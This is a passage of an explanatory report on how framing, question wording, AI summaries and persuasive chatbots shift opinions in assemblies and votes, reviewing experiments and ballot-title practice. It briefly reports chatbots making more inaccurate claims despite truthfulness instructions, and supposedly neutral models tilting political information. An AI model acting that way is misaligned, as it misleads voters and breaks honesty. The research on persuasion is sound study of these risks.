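Unlike survey respondents, who answer alone, members of an assembly talk to each other first. Druckman and Nelson designed an experiment to test how conversation affects people's responses to a framing they have already received.

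In spring 2001 the researchers paid 261 people, mostly students at a large American university, to take part in what they described as a study of learning from the news. The Senate was about to debate the McCain-Feingold bill, which would ban unlimited "soft money" donations to political parties. Each participant read one of two articles laid out to look like pages from the *New York Times* website.

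The two articles were nearly identical. Both reported that supporters of the bill wanted to limit the influence of special interests and that opponents thought it violated free speech. They differed in the headline and in the closing quotation from a law professor. In one article she said that free speech takes precedence over limiting special interests, and in the other she said the reverse.

Some participants filled in a questionnaire straight after reading. The others first talked in groups of four, or occasionally three. In the uniform groups everyone had read the same article, and in the mixed groups two people had read each article. Members stated their views in random order, then talked freely for up to six minutes without a facilitator. A control group of 49 people did no reading or discussion.

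The table gives average support for the bill on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants did | Free-speech article | Special-interests article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answered alone | 4.53 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Talked in a uniform group | 4.57 | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Talked in a mixed group | 4.66 | 4.81 | 0.15 |
| Control group (no article) | 4.52 | 4.52 | none |

Conversation nearly closed the gap when people had read different articles, but left it almost as large as before when they had all read the same one. Druckman and Nelson had also expected the same-article groups to become more extreme, as like-minded groups often do, but those groups didn't. One explanation they offer is that a few members already held opposing views.

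The articles worked mainly by changing which considerations people thought important. Among those who answered alone, readers of the free-speech article rated the importance of free speech at 5.26 out of 7, compared with 4.58 among readers of the other article. In the mixed groups, both sets of readers rated it at 4.69. The conversation probably corrected the emphasis rather than supplying missing facts, since both articles mentioned both arguments and each member met people who had come away with a different idea of what mattered. If both articles had left out the same fact, a mixed group would have learned it only from a member who already knew it.

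The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only 64 people, in about 16 groups, took part in mixed discussions. The standard error of their 0.15-point gap is about 0.45, so the true gap could be as large as the one among people who read alone. The gaps in the uniform and mixed groups differ by 0.52 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. That difference is too imprecise to establish that the two kinds of group differed, even though Druckman and Nelson found a significant effect only in the uniform groups (at a lenient 10% threshold). These standard errors also treat participants as independent, although people in the same group had just influenced each other.

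An experimenter would need about 1,400 people in discussion groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and more because group members influence each other. Druckman and Nelson had 133. One reason to take their result seriously is that it is consistent with the survey about the hate group, in which hearing both sides also removed the effect. But it is not strong enough for a city to rely on without testing it again.

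### What the control group adds

The control group averaged 4.52, almost the same as people who had read the free-speech article. Only the article about special interests shifted opinions. Druckman and Nelson suggest that the free-speech argument did little to change people's minds because they may find it hard to see why spending money counts as speech.

These results show the problem of unequal strength from the housing vote example in real data. If a city had randomly assigned these two articles and pooled the answers, average support would have been about 4.9, or 0.4 points above the control group. The 0.75-point gap between the arms would not have shown that only one article had shifted opinion.

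The mixed groups averaged 4.73, which is closer to the control group's average than the pooled answers of people who read alone. This fits the idea that conversation reduces the effect of slant in a way averaging can't, although the differences are too small to rule out chance. The control group is also an imperfect baseline because its members had not read what the bill would do, so some of the extra support among readers may have come from learning about the bill rather than from the slant.

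Druckman and Nelson do not claim that unframed opinions are better. They also consider it circular to say that deliberation improves opinions when a good opinion is defined as one that deliberation produces.

A small gap between the arms after mixed discussion also doesn't rule out steering. If one article were so persuasive that its readers won over everyone else at the table, both arms would report the same level of support, even though that article had decided the result. To detect this, an organizer needs a control group or a ballot taken before the discussion.

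### Which people move, and for how long

Druckman and Nelson also measured how readily participants form opinions in general, a trait called the need to evaluate. The articles had less effect on people who scored high on it, perhaps because they already had an opinion about campaign finance.

By contrast, once the researchers controlled for the need to evaluate, the articles had more effect on politically knowledgeable people, who may find it easier to connect a new argument with a policy. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether knowledge protects people from framing, and Druckman and Nelson think this was because those researchers had not separated knowing about politics from already having an opinion. So teaching assembly members about a subject will not necessarily make them less sensitive to the wording of a briefing.

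Ten days later, Druckman and Nelson resurveyed the people who had answered alone or talked in uniform groups, and about half replied. The gap between readers of the two articles had shrunk to 0.41 points and was no longer statistically significant, so they concluded that the effect had disappeared. But 70 replies were too few to tell whether it had disappeared or only halved. If framing effects do fade this quickly, a city could reduce them by leaving time between the briefing and the vote, though members who kept the text could reread it the night before.

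### One wording for a whole group

Price and his colleagues assigned framings to groups instead of individuals. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, 235 people in 50 online groups typed messages to each other about whether the law should recognize same-sex partnerships. The participants came from a national panel and had attended an average of about five earlier discussions. Seventeen groups were conservative, 15 were liberal and 18 were politically mixed.

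The researchers randomly assigned each discussion group one of two framings. In one, the moderator opened by asking about "civil unions for gay couples" and, about five minutes later, asked whether this was a matter of equal rights. In the other, the moderator asked about "marriage for homosexuals" and then about special rights. The researchers counted the arguments for and against recognition in each discussion, which lasted 10 or 11 minutes.

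The table shows the average number of arguments in favor of recognition.

| Type of group | "Civil unions" prompt | "Homosexual marriage" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Politically mixed | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| Liberal | 2.43 | 4.38 |
| All groups | 2.58 | 2.65 |

Conservative groups produced three times as many supportive arguments under the "civil unions" prompt, while liberal groups produced nearly twice as many under the "homosexual marriage" prompt. These reactions cancelled out in the average, so an organizer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the wording made no difference. Goldin and Reck's frame-defiers, who move against a framing's push, can hide its influence in the same way. Here the people who moved in opposite directions had recognizably different politics, so a city that collects data on its members' politics could check for this by comparing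 the arms within each political group.

The pattern is only suggestive. Price and his colleagues had predicted a general effect of the wording, which they did not find, and had expected each side to respond most strongly to its own side's language. The types of group showed a statistically significant difference in their response to the wording on only two of the seven measures analyzed, the number of supportive arguments and the number of positive statements.

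They also noticed that groups seemed provoked by their opponents' language. Conservative groups posted about 22 messages after the "civil unions" prompt and 16 after the other one, while liberal groups posted about 11 and 16, respectively. The difference fell short of conventional statistical significance, but it suggests that a slanted text might sometimes produce a livelier discussion among the people it is slanted against.

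The discussions went beyond the prompts. Many groups brought up equal rights or special rights before the moderator mentioned either. One politically mixed group, asked about civil unions, immediately began discussing marriage and the biblical story of Sodom and Gomorrah. Participants had already picked up framings from churches, news reports, friends and their own lives, so the prompt was only one of many influences. They would bring fewer framings of their own to a subject that few of them had thought about, such as the housing system's error rate.

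Support for encouraging states to recognize gay or lesbian marriages barely changed, going from 28% of respondents before the discussions to just over 30% after the election. The change did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Nearly half of the participants had been strongly opposed at the start, so this may have been an unusually hard subject to change minds on.

The prompts also may not have been two framings of one question. Marriage and civil unions were different legal statuses, so someone could consistently support civil unions and oppose marriage without being sensitive to framing. Many gay activists would have preferred marriage. Price and his colleagues didn't try to write strictly parallel versions, because they wanted each prompt to reflect the language one side was using at the time.

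All the members of each politically mixed group received the same prompt. These groups made an average of 6.1 arguments against recognition after the "civil unions" prompt and 3.2 after the "homosexual marriage" prompt, the opposite of what the supporters who chose the phrase "civil unions" would have hoped. With nine groups for each prompt, the difference could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that inviting people with different views will neutralize a briefing they all share.

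### Changing the order of the agenda

An organizer can also vary the order in which groups discuss subjects. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) did this in a Deliberative Poll around New Haven, Connecticut, which they describe in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, invite them to a weekend of discussion, and survey them again at the end. Participants receive a balanced briefing, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree.

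The New Haven poll, held in March 2002, covered whether the local airport should expand and whether towns should share some of the property tax they collect from new businesses. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came for the weekend. The researchers divided them at random into 16 small groups. On Saturday morning, eight groups discussed the airport and the other eight discussed tax sharing, and in the afternoon they swapped. On Sunday everyone discussed both subjects again. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the weekend, in writing at midday on Saturday, and again at the end.

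The working-paper version reports opinions on tax sharing as an index from −1 to 1. Positive values mean people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue.

| Order of discussion | Before the weekend | Saturday midday | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

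At midday the two halves disagreed about tax sharing because only one had discussed it, but by the end their views were almost the same. Everyone had received the briefing materials before arriving, yet the people who discussed the airport first had hardly changed their view of tax sharing by midday. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from the discussions rather than the reading.

In both halves, a policy of state encouragement for towns to share revenue would initially have beaten every other policy in a head-to-head vote. In each half, the winner changed to voluntary sharing during the session when that half discussed the subject. Because the agenda order differed between the halves, a vote at midday would have produced a different winner in each, but a vote on Sunday would have produced the same winner in both.

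Discussion also made people's rankings easier to combine. Farrar and colleagues measured how many participants' rankings fit a single line from full local control to compulsory sharing, with each person liking an option less the further it was from their favorite. When everyone's rankings fit such a line, majority voting cannot produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. The share of participants whose rankings fit rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend. By midday, it had reached 78% among those who discussed tax sharing first, compared with 63% among the others. Averaging the two halves at midday would have combined a group that had largely come to see the options in the same way with one that had not.

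On the airport, by contrast, both halves became less keen on expansion before midday, and the extra change among those who had discussed the airport was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers think this was because people already knew the subject well. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

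The experiment doesn't show that order stops mattering once everybody has discussed everything. The Sunday session came between the second discussion and the last questionnaire, so nobody knows how much the two halves differed on Saturday evening. At the end, the people who had discussed tax sharing first answered 67% of the factual questions about it correctly, and the others answered 52% correctly, although there were only two questions. The researchers also varied the order of subjects, not the order of arguments for and against one proposal, and the latter is closer to what a slanted briefing would change.

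In Farrar and colleagues' design, everybody eventually discussed both subjects, so the experiment varied only the timing and nobody got a worse program. The housing assembly could copy this by having half the members read text A in the morning and text B in the afternoon, while the other half did the reverse, with a ballot in between. The midday ballot would measure how much the texts differ in their effects, and the final vote would come from people who had read both. However, members might be reluctant to change their minds after voting at midday.

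### Mixed tables or separate tables

Suppose the assembly's 100 members sit at ten tables and each has time to read only one text. The city could give everyone at a table the same text or put both texts at every table. Either way, 50 members read each text, but the two designs have different effects.

If everyone at a table reads the same text, their discussion starts from one account of the proposal. In Druckman and Nelson's uniform groups, such discussion did little to weaken the framing. The city would then rely on the final count to balance the texts against each other, and the count would be noisier because members sensitive to framing at the same table would shift in the same direction.

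If each table includes readers of both texts, they may correct each other's emphasis before anybody votes. Fewer votes would then depend on which text a person was randomly assigned, which counting the votes alone can't achieve. But once the two sets of readers have compared notes, the final gap between their votes no longer measures the influence of the texts alone.

A city that wants both benefits could have members vote privately after reading, discuss at mixed tables, and then vote again. The first vote would measure the effect of the texts, and the second would decide the matter. Comparing the two would also show whether the discussion moved everybody towards one text.

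Organizers should randomize the texts separately within each table. If a coin toss decides what each person reads, all four members of a small table will get the same text one time in eight. At a table of ten this happens only about once in 500, but lopsided splits such as eight to two are still common. An organizer can avoid this by giving each table of ten five copies of each text and randomizing only who gets which.

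To find out whether mixed tables work better, the city would have to seat some members at uniform ones. Farrar and colleagues point out that in experiments like this, only some participants get the best version of the process, which leaves fewer people who can show what the public thinks after proper discussion. A trial with volunteers before the real assembly would avoid giving some voting members a worse briefing than others.

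These experiments differ from the housing case in several ways. The discussions about campaign finance and civil unions lasted minutes, and although the New Haven poll lasted a weekend, its results were not binding. People wrote all the texts and talked only with other people. If members at every table could question the AI system that had written both texts, that system would influence all the tables, and mixing the texts would no longer guarantee that a table heard an independent view.

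## Experiments with search rankings, AI summaries and chatbots

Search engines, AI summaries and chatbots influence what people read before they make up their minds. In several experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to versions of these tools that leaned in opposite directions. They reported the results for each version separately, so readers can calculate how much influence would have remained after pooling the versions, although the researchers were not testing this.

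### The same results in three orders

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, came closest to testing a remedy. In the spring of 2015 they recruited 3,600 people online and asked them about the coming British election, in which Prime Minister David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. Most participants lived in the United States, and few were likely to have strong opinions about either man.

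Participants read short neutral biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then said again whom they would vote for. The engine always returned the same 30 real web pages, 15 favoring each candidate, spread over five pages of results. One group saw the web pages in order from most favorable to Cameron to most favorable to Miliband, another saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages favoring each candidate in alternation.

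Participants could read all 30 pages, but clicks and reading time fell steeply down the list. Someone who stopped after the first page of results in a one-sided list had read about only one side, so the order also affected which facts people saw.

In the two one-sided groups, the number of people who intended to vote for the candidate favored by their list rose by 39.0% in relative terms, from about 49% of these participants to 68%.

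The researchers also tested warnings, with 1,200 people in each version of the experiment. A banner saying which candidate the ranking favored cut the increase to 22.1%. When they also marked each result to show which candidate that page favored, the increase fell to 13.8%. Epstein and colleagues concluded that only the alternating list eliminated the effect, and compared that list to an equal-time rule.

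Only 8.1% of participants who got no warning showed signs of noticing the slant, and those who did moved further towards the favored candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these people took the ranking as evidence that the candidate deserved it. A city therefore can't assume that members who spot a slanted briefing will discount it.

### Pooling compared with alternation

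The alternating list balances what each participant sees. The two one-sided groups were the same size, so pooling them shows what balancing across participants would have achieved with the same 30 pages.

The table shows switches to Miliband minus switches to Cameron as a percentage of each group, calculated from the researchers' counts of people who switched candidates.

| Warning | Cameron's pages first | Miliband's pages first | Both groups pooled | Alternating list |
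|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | +23.8 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
| Banner | −8.3 | +13.8 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Banner and a mark on each result | −3.8 | +9.3 | +2.8 | −0.3 |

Pooling did not cancel the two slants exactly, because the list that favored Miliband had a larger effect each time. Epstein and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Their participants leaned left and knew more about Cameron at the start, and the pages favoring Cameron may have been less persuasive.

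But the alternating list also moved people towards Miliband in two of the three versions, so part of the pooled tilt may come from learning about a less familiar candidate. The differences between the pooled and alternating groups were never larger than chance could explain. Preferences followed much the same pattern. On a scale from 5 points for Miliband to 5 points for Cameron, the two groups shown one-sided lists without a warning ended 2.71 points apart. Their combined average was 0.27 points on Miliband's side, while the average for the alternating list was 0.02 points on Cameron's side.

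Pooling did nearly as well as alternation for the total but much worse for the participants. Without a warning, the votes of the two one-sided groups moved about 38 points apart, so at least 38 people in 100 would have voted according to the list they happened to get. That is almost twice the share of framing-sensitive members in the housing vote. If a clerk assigned the lists by coin toss in an assembly of 100, the result would vary by about three votes from one draw to the next, which alternation avoids.

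People who saw the alternating list without a warning switched candidates almost as often as people in the one-sided groups (about 23% compared with 26%), but their switches were split roughly evenly between the two directions.

The alternating list leaned slightly towards Cameron, scoring 0.39 on the researchers' measure of ranking bias, compared with about 2.85 for the one-sided lists. Starting half of the lists with each candidate would probably have balanced this lean too.

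Epstein and colleagues call their results an upper bound. They chose the most one-sided pages they could find, and their participants searched only once, about an election in which most of them could not vote. Residents deciding about their own city's housing benefit might be harder to influence.

### AI summaries on a search page

Many search engines now put an AI-written summary on the results page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how one-sided summaries affect readers' attitudes. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

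The researchers had a language model write 100-word summaries of these results that stressed only the benefits or only the harms. They randomly assigned people to see a page with one of the summaries at the top or in the middle, or a page without a summary.

The table shows how far each summary moved people on six-point scales, compared with the no-summary group. Positive numbers are shifts toward the benefit summary. The last column shows the shift that would remain if half the participants got each summary.

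| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 | −0.34 | −0.14 |

The two summaries' effects on attitudes almost exactly cancelled out, but the harm summary seems to have had a stronger effect on policy views. That difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Still, if a city found that two texts had equally strong effects on whether people liked its housing system, it could not assume the same would hold in a vote on what the system may do.

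Whether two summaries balance each other can also depend on the audience. The benefit summary had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, while the harm summary's effect depended less on familiarity. Two texts that balance each other among well-informed volunteers might therefore sway ordinary residents towards the benefits.

Xu and colleagues shuffled the search results for every participant, but the summaries still moved opinion, even though they contained only information already on the page. If the housing system gave members the same one-sided summary above residents' letters, shuffling the letters would do little to correct it. Moving the summary down the page would not be enough either. Summaries at the top affected attitudes more than those in the middle, but the researchers found no significant difference for intentions or policy.

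The experiment was brief and artificial. Participants could not click on the results, and half finished the whole survey in under five minutes. People who could open the sources might rely on the summary less, or might not bother to open them.

### Summaries before or after the evidence

Another experiment varied whether people saw an AI summary before or after customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the seller's description of each product and rated it. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, rated the product again, read whichever they had not yet seen, and rated it a last time. The researchers altered real Amazon summaries to make positive and negative versions, and each participant saw every combination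 of positive and negative summaries and reviews.

The table shows how far the summary shifted people's attitudes in the direction of its slant, on a five-point scale. The figures are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates for a participant with an average earlier rating.

| When people read the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
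| After the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The summary was more than twice as influential when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews.

Rotating the order of names on a ballot spreads an advantage that any candidate could get, but here only the summary gains from coming first. If half the participants read the summary first and half read it last, its average influence is about 0.64 points, compared with 0.39 if everyone reads it last. There is no reason to treat the average as the correct level of influence. A city that wants residents' letters to count for more than the summary of them should put the letters first for everyone instead of randomizing the order.

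Wang and colleagues measured how much each source influenced people as they read it, but did not compare final ratings between the two orders. People who read the summary first may have given nearly the same final ratings as people who read the reviews first. Negative summaries may also have had a large effect because people who have read only a seller's description have more enthusiasm to lose than to gain.

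Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, but in about 28% of cases they gave the reviews more credit when the summary had moved them more. So a city can't measure a briefing's effect by asking members whether it swayed them.

### Chatbots for opposing candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of opposed AI advisers. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in Canada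 they instructed some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

If each election is treated as a two-way race, splitting participants evenly between the chatbots would leave an average shift of half the difference between their effects, as with two texts of unequal strength. The table shows this calculation for the changes in voting intention that Lin and colleagues report, in percentage points.

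| Experiment | Gain for one candidate from their own chatbot | Gain for the rival from the rival's chatbot | Left after a half-and-half split |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, 2.1 | Trump, 1.4 | 0.4 for Harris |
| Canada, ordinary instructions | Carney, 5.0 | Poilievre, 7.2 | 1.1 for Poilievre |
| Canada, chatbots told to avoid facts | Carney, 5.0 | Poilievre, 2.5 | 1.3 for Carney |

The instruction made a large difference to Pierre Poilievre's gain but no significant difference to Mark Carney's, so both Canadian rows use the same figure for Carney. Which candidate the half-and-half split favours therefore depends on an instruction that both chatbots received. Any of the three remainders could be due to chance, but even a tilt of one point would decide a close vote.

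Random assignment removed most of the chatbots' influence on the overall vote. Giving every Canadian participant the pro-Poilievre chatbot would have moved the vote by about 7 points, and splitting participants between the two candidates' chatbots reduces that to about 1. But participants were still 8 to 10 points more likely to choose either Canadian candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's, so at least that share of votes depended on which chatbot participants were assigned.

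In the American election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on voting intentions did not differ detectably between the two camps. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that chatbots moved opponents more than supporters on a finer scale of candidate preference. If the same were true of votes, assigning half of a lopsided group to each side's chatbot would pull the group towards the middle. Suppose 70 of 100 members favor a proposal, and each chatbot persuades one in five of the people it talks to who hold the opposite view. The No chatbot talks to 35 supporters of the proposal and converts seven, while the Yes chatbot talks to 15 opponents and converts three. Support falls from 70 to 66, although the chatbots are equally persuasive.

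The chatbots on each side were equally persuasive, but they were not equally accurate. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and AI models, even though the researchers had told them to remain truthful. Random assignment could therefore balance the total influence while giving half of the voters worse information. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the two chatbots had mirror-image instructions and the difference appeared only in what they wrote.

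About a third of the shift remained a month later, so a short pause between the briefing and the vote would not remove it. The shifts were larger in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, exceeding 10 points on a 100-point scale. Voters may hold weaker views about a measure like that than about Donald Trump, and residents' views about who signs housing decisions may be weaker still.

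Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A chatbot that presents itself as a neutral briefing might have more influence because people are less guarded, or less influence because its arguments are weaker.

### How unequal two chatbots can be

Vargiu and Nai also describe a larger study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It helps to estimate how badly matched two opposed chatbots could be.

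Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power behind them. If the Yes chatbot ran on a model with ten times the computing power of the No chatbot's, splitting participants evenly between the two would still leave a tilt of about 0.8 points toward Yes.

Further training mattered more. Models that developers had tuned for persuasion were up to 50% more effective than the same models without that tuning. If an untuned No chatbot moved people by 8 points and a tuned Yes chatbot moved them by 12, the pooled result would be off by 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot using every method at once, including personal tailoring, could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. If the opposing chatbot moved people by 8 points, the 16-point average shift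 would put the pooled result off by 4 points.

So a city that lets each side bring its own chatbot should not expect randomization to make the contest fair, since the richer side can buy a more persuasive one. Requiring both sides to use the same model would remove that advantage, although the Canadian results suggest that one model can still argue better for one side than for the other. The most persuasive settings also made the models less accurate, so a rule that rewarded persuasiveness on both sides could leave every member worse informed.

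Replacing the AI system with a person does not provide a neutral baseline either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots that argued for a more favorable view of immigration with a video of a human advocate making the same kind of case. Both shifted people's views relative to a placebo, and their effects were not distinguishable immediately afterwards or five weeks later. The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how current systems would compare with people. Still, if a human official answered some members' questions in the housing assembly, the official's own slant would affect the comparison.

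### Rotating AI models

The city could instead assign members to different companies' AI systems and pool the results. This is easier to organize than writing a case for each side, but it assumes that the systems lean in different directions.

*DeliberationBench*, a 2026 experiment, compared six models on 65 policy proposals and found that they moved people in similar ways, so rotating the models across participants would have changed little. Suppose that three systems push the housing vote towards Yes by 4, 5 and 6 points. If the city assigns a third of the members to each system, it avoids the risk of picking the worst one and gives up the chance of picking the best, but the average push is still 5 points.

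Older evidence also suggests that different models can lean the same way politically. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) had people discuss the American presidential candidates with language models that were supposed to lead an insightful conversation without arguing for anybody. The information the models gave often favored Joe Biden. Of 312 Trump supporters, 58 moved towards Biden, by 16 points on average, and 15 moved further towards Trump. Some of the Trump supporters reacted against what they saw as bias, and developers have since replaced those models. Still, pooling several models with this lean would not have produced a neutral adviser.

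Rotation protects better against a fault in only one system than against a shared one. If someone tampered with one of four systems so that it pushed people by 12 points, and the other three had no slant, the pooled result would move by 3 points. The city could also see that one arm differed from the others and investigate. Models from different companies are more useful here than copies of one model, even if the companies' models usually have similar slants.

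*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares systems by randomly assigning people to a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and randomly assigning the model's instructions on how to persuade them. All four models argued for the same side of an issue. This design can show whether one system is more persuasive than another, but not which way each would lean if nobody told it what to argue, which the city would also need to know.

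### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of randomized framings in AI-informed deliberation. Such a test would randomly give each participant one of two AI-written framings of a proposal, let participants discuss it, and compare their pooled vote with the votes of groups in which everyone received the same framing or everyone received both.

No existing experiment combines opposed AI framings, a balanced condition, group discussion and votes on an issue. Epstein and colleagues compared opposed rankings with a balanced one, but their participants searched alone, without discussion. Lin and colleagues had opposed chatbots but no group that talked to both. Xu and colleagues had opposed summaries and a control group, but no balanced summary and no discussion. The group experiments on campaign finance and civil unions included discussion, but people rather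 than AI wrote the framings. The DELIBERATION.IO pilot reported participants' feelings about the process, not votes on an issue.

The tilt that remains after pooling is usually much smaller than the gap between arms, so it is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the pooled vote and a control group's vote, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of the two groups if they used final votes alone. If they also asked people beforehand how they would vote, and only one in ten changed their vote, about 1,700 in each group would be enough.

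If participants hold discussions at tables of ten, and the changes in their votes have a correlation of 0.1 within each table, the study would need nearly twice as many participants, or about 3,300 in each group. That is more than 30 assemblies of 100 people in each group. An online platform could recruit that many people more cheaply than a city could.

A smaller study could still answer part of the question, because estimating how many votes depended on the random assignment takes fewer people than measuring the tilt that remains after randomization. Researchers could randomly assign tables so that all members read the same text, different members read opposed texts, or every member reads both. Members would vote privately before and after the discussion. Some tables could also question the AI system that wrote the texts, which would show whether its answers move both groups of readers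 in the same direction.

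## Who writes the framings in practice

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote or chose the opposing versions, and most tried to treat each side fairly. In a real vote, someone with a stake in the result often writes the question. Referendums, ballot measures and online voting guides provide evidence of who wrote the wording and how much it mattered. They nearly always gave every voter the same version, so the writer's choice affected everyone.

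### The question on Britain's EU membership

In 2015 the British government introduced a bill for a referendum on leaving the European Union, and the government itself proposed the question. The UK government's *Government publishes EU Referendum Bill* gives the wording as "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" Voters would answer Yes or No.

The law required the Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees British elections, to report to Parliament on whether voters would understand the question. The Commission hired the research agency GfK to hold five focus groups and 89 interviews, most of them short, and consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts (Electoral Commission, 2015). Voters understood the question, and the Commission thought it was "not significantly leading". But some campaigners and members of the public saw it as biased,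 because it mentioned only remaining and made Yes the answer for the status quo. The Commission worried that people who wanted to leave would not accept the result if Remain won.

It therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing Yes and No with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". BBC News' *EU referendum* reported that ministers promptly agreed. Parliament wrote the new wording into law.

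The government proposed the question, GfK and the Commission tested it, and Parliament decided. But the Commission had suggested both options in 2013, when an earlier referendum bill was before Parliament. The government put the first into its own bill, and the Commission then recommended the second, which it had not had time to test fully in 2013.

Interviews can show that people find a question unfair, but not how many votes it would shift. Split-sample polls give some idea. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two of them from the months before the change. The pollster ICM found an 18-point lead for staying in the EU when the answers were Yes and No, and a 10-point lead when "remain" was one of the answers. ComRes, another pollster, found a 27-point lead for "yes" and an 18-point lead for "stay in". If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size, chance could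 explain either drop alone, but the two together were slightly larger than chance could explain.

YouGov's *The effect of changing the EU membership option from 'Yes' to 'No'* tested a different change, asking half the respondents whether Britain should remain a member and the other half whether it should leave, so each side had the Yes answer in one version. Staying in led by 7 points in one version and 8 in the other. With over 2,300 people in each half, the test could have missed a four-point effect, but it showed no sign of the large advantage that some opponents of the EU had feared from the word "Yes". If the wording did matter, naming both options probably mattered more than which side got the positive answer.

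Leave won in 2016 by just under 4 points. The polls were taken a year earlier, before most of the campaign, so they don't show that the original question would have reversed the result. Nobody can now find out whether it would have, because every voter answered the same question.

### Officials who write ballot titles

In about half of the American states, citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures. Voters then see a short official description, called the ballot title. Ballotpedia's *Ballot title* lists who drafts it in 24 states, usually the attorney general or the secretary of state, who are elected politicians in most states. Boards draft it in Colorado and Ohio, and the legislature's lawyers draft it in Utah. Florida lets the measure's sponsors write the title, but the secretary of state and the state supreme court must approve it.

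A larger committee can still include politicians. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Direct Democracy in the States* describes an 18-member commission in Alabama that writes a statement explaining each proposed constitutional amendment. Its members include the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state House, or people they send instead.

Legislatures can influence titles without writing them. Ballotpedia reports that since 2021 Colorado has required the titles of initiatives that change tax revenue to include language such as a list of public programs that could be affected. In 2022 the state's voters approved another rule, which requires titles about income tax to describe the effect on people at different income levels. Both rules add accurate and relevant information, but they also draw voters' attention to certain consequences of a tax change and not others,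 as a framing does.

A ballot measure's title can have a large effect on support for it. In an experiment by Hastings and Cann, summarized by The Journalist's Resource, about 39% of participants supported a measure to ban same-sex marriage when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% did when it was titled "Protect Marriage". The title alone made a difference of about 12 points. States often prohibit argumentative titles, but Hastings and Cann acknowledge that people disagree about which titles are argumentative.

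The political scientist Craig Burnett co-authored a 2015 study that tested ballot wording on two issues where he expected people to have made up their minds. "Simple changes to the text had significant impacts," he told the conservative news site The Daily Signal for its article *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*. The effect shrank greatly when participants also learned which well-known interest groups supported or opposed the measure. An assembly could easily do the same by listing the tenants' groups, unions and companies on each side at the top of every briefing.

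Burnett added that it is hard to know whether wording has changed the result of a real election. An administrative failure in California's 2010 election made this easier to study. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language of two propositions, but Fresno County did not make them, so its voters saw the old wording while voters elsewhere saw the new one. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) used this difference to estimate the effect on both measures. The wording affected the vote on the low-profile measure but had no significant effect on Proposition 23, an attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law that both sides had campaigned on heavily.

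Counties were not randomly assigned their wording, and Fresno may differ from the rest of California in ways that affect the result. Still, the finding is consistent with Burnett's, because a busy campaign supplies the kind of information that reduced the effect in his experiment. The housing proposal would be a low-profile measure for most residents, which is a reason to expect the briefing to influence them more than it would in a national referendum.

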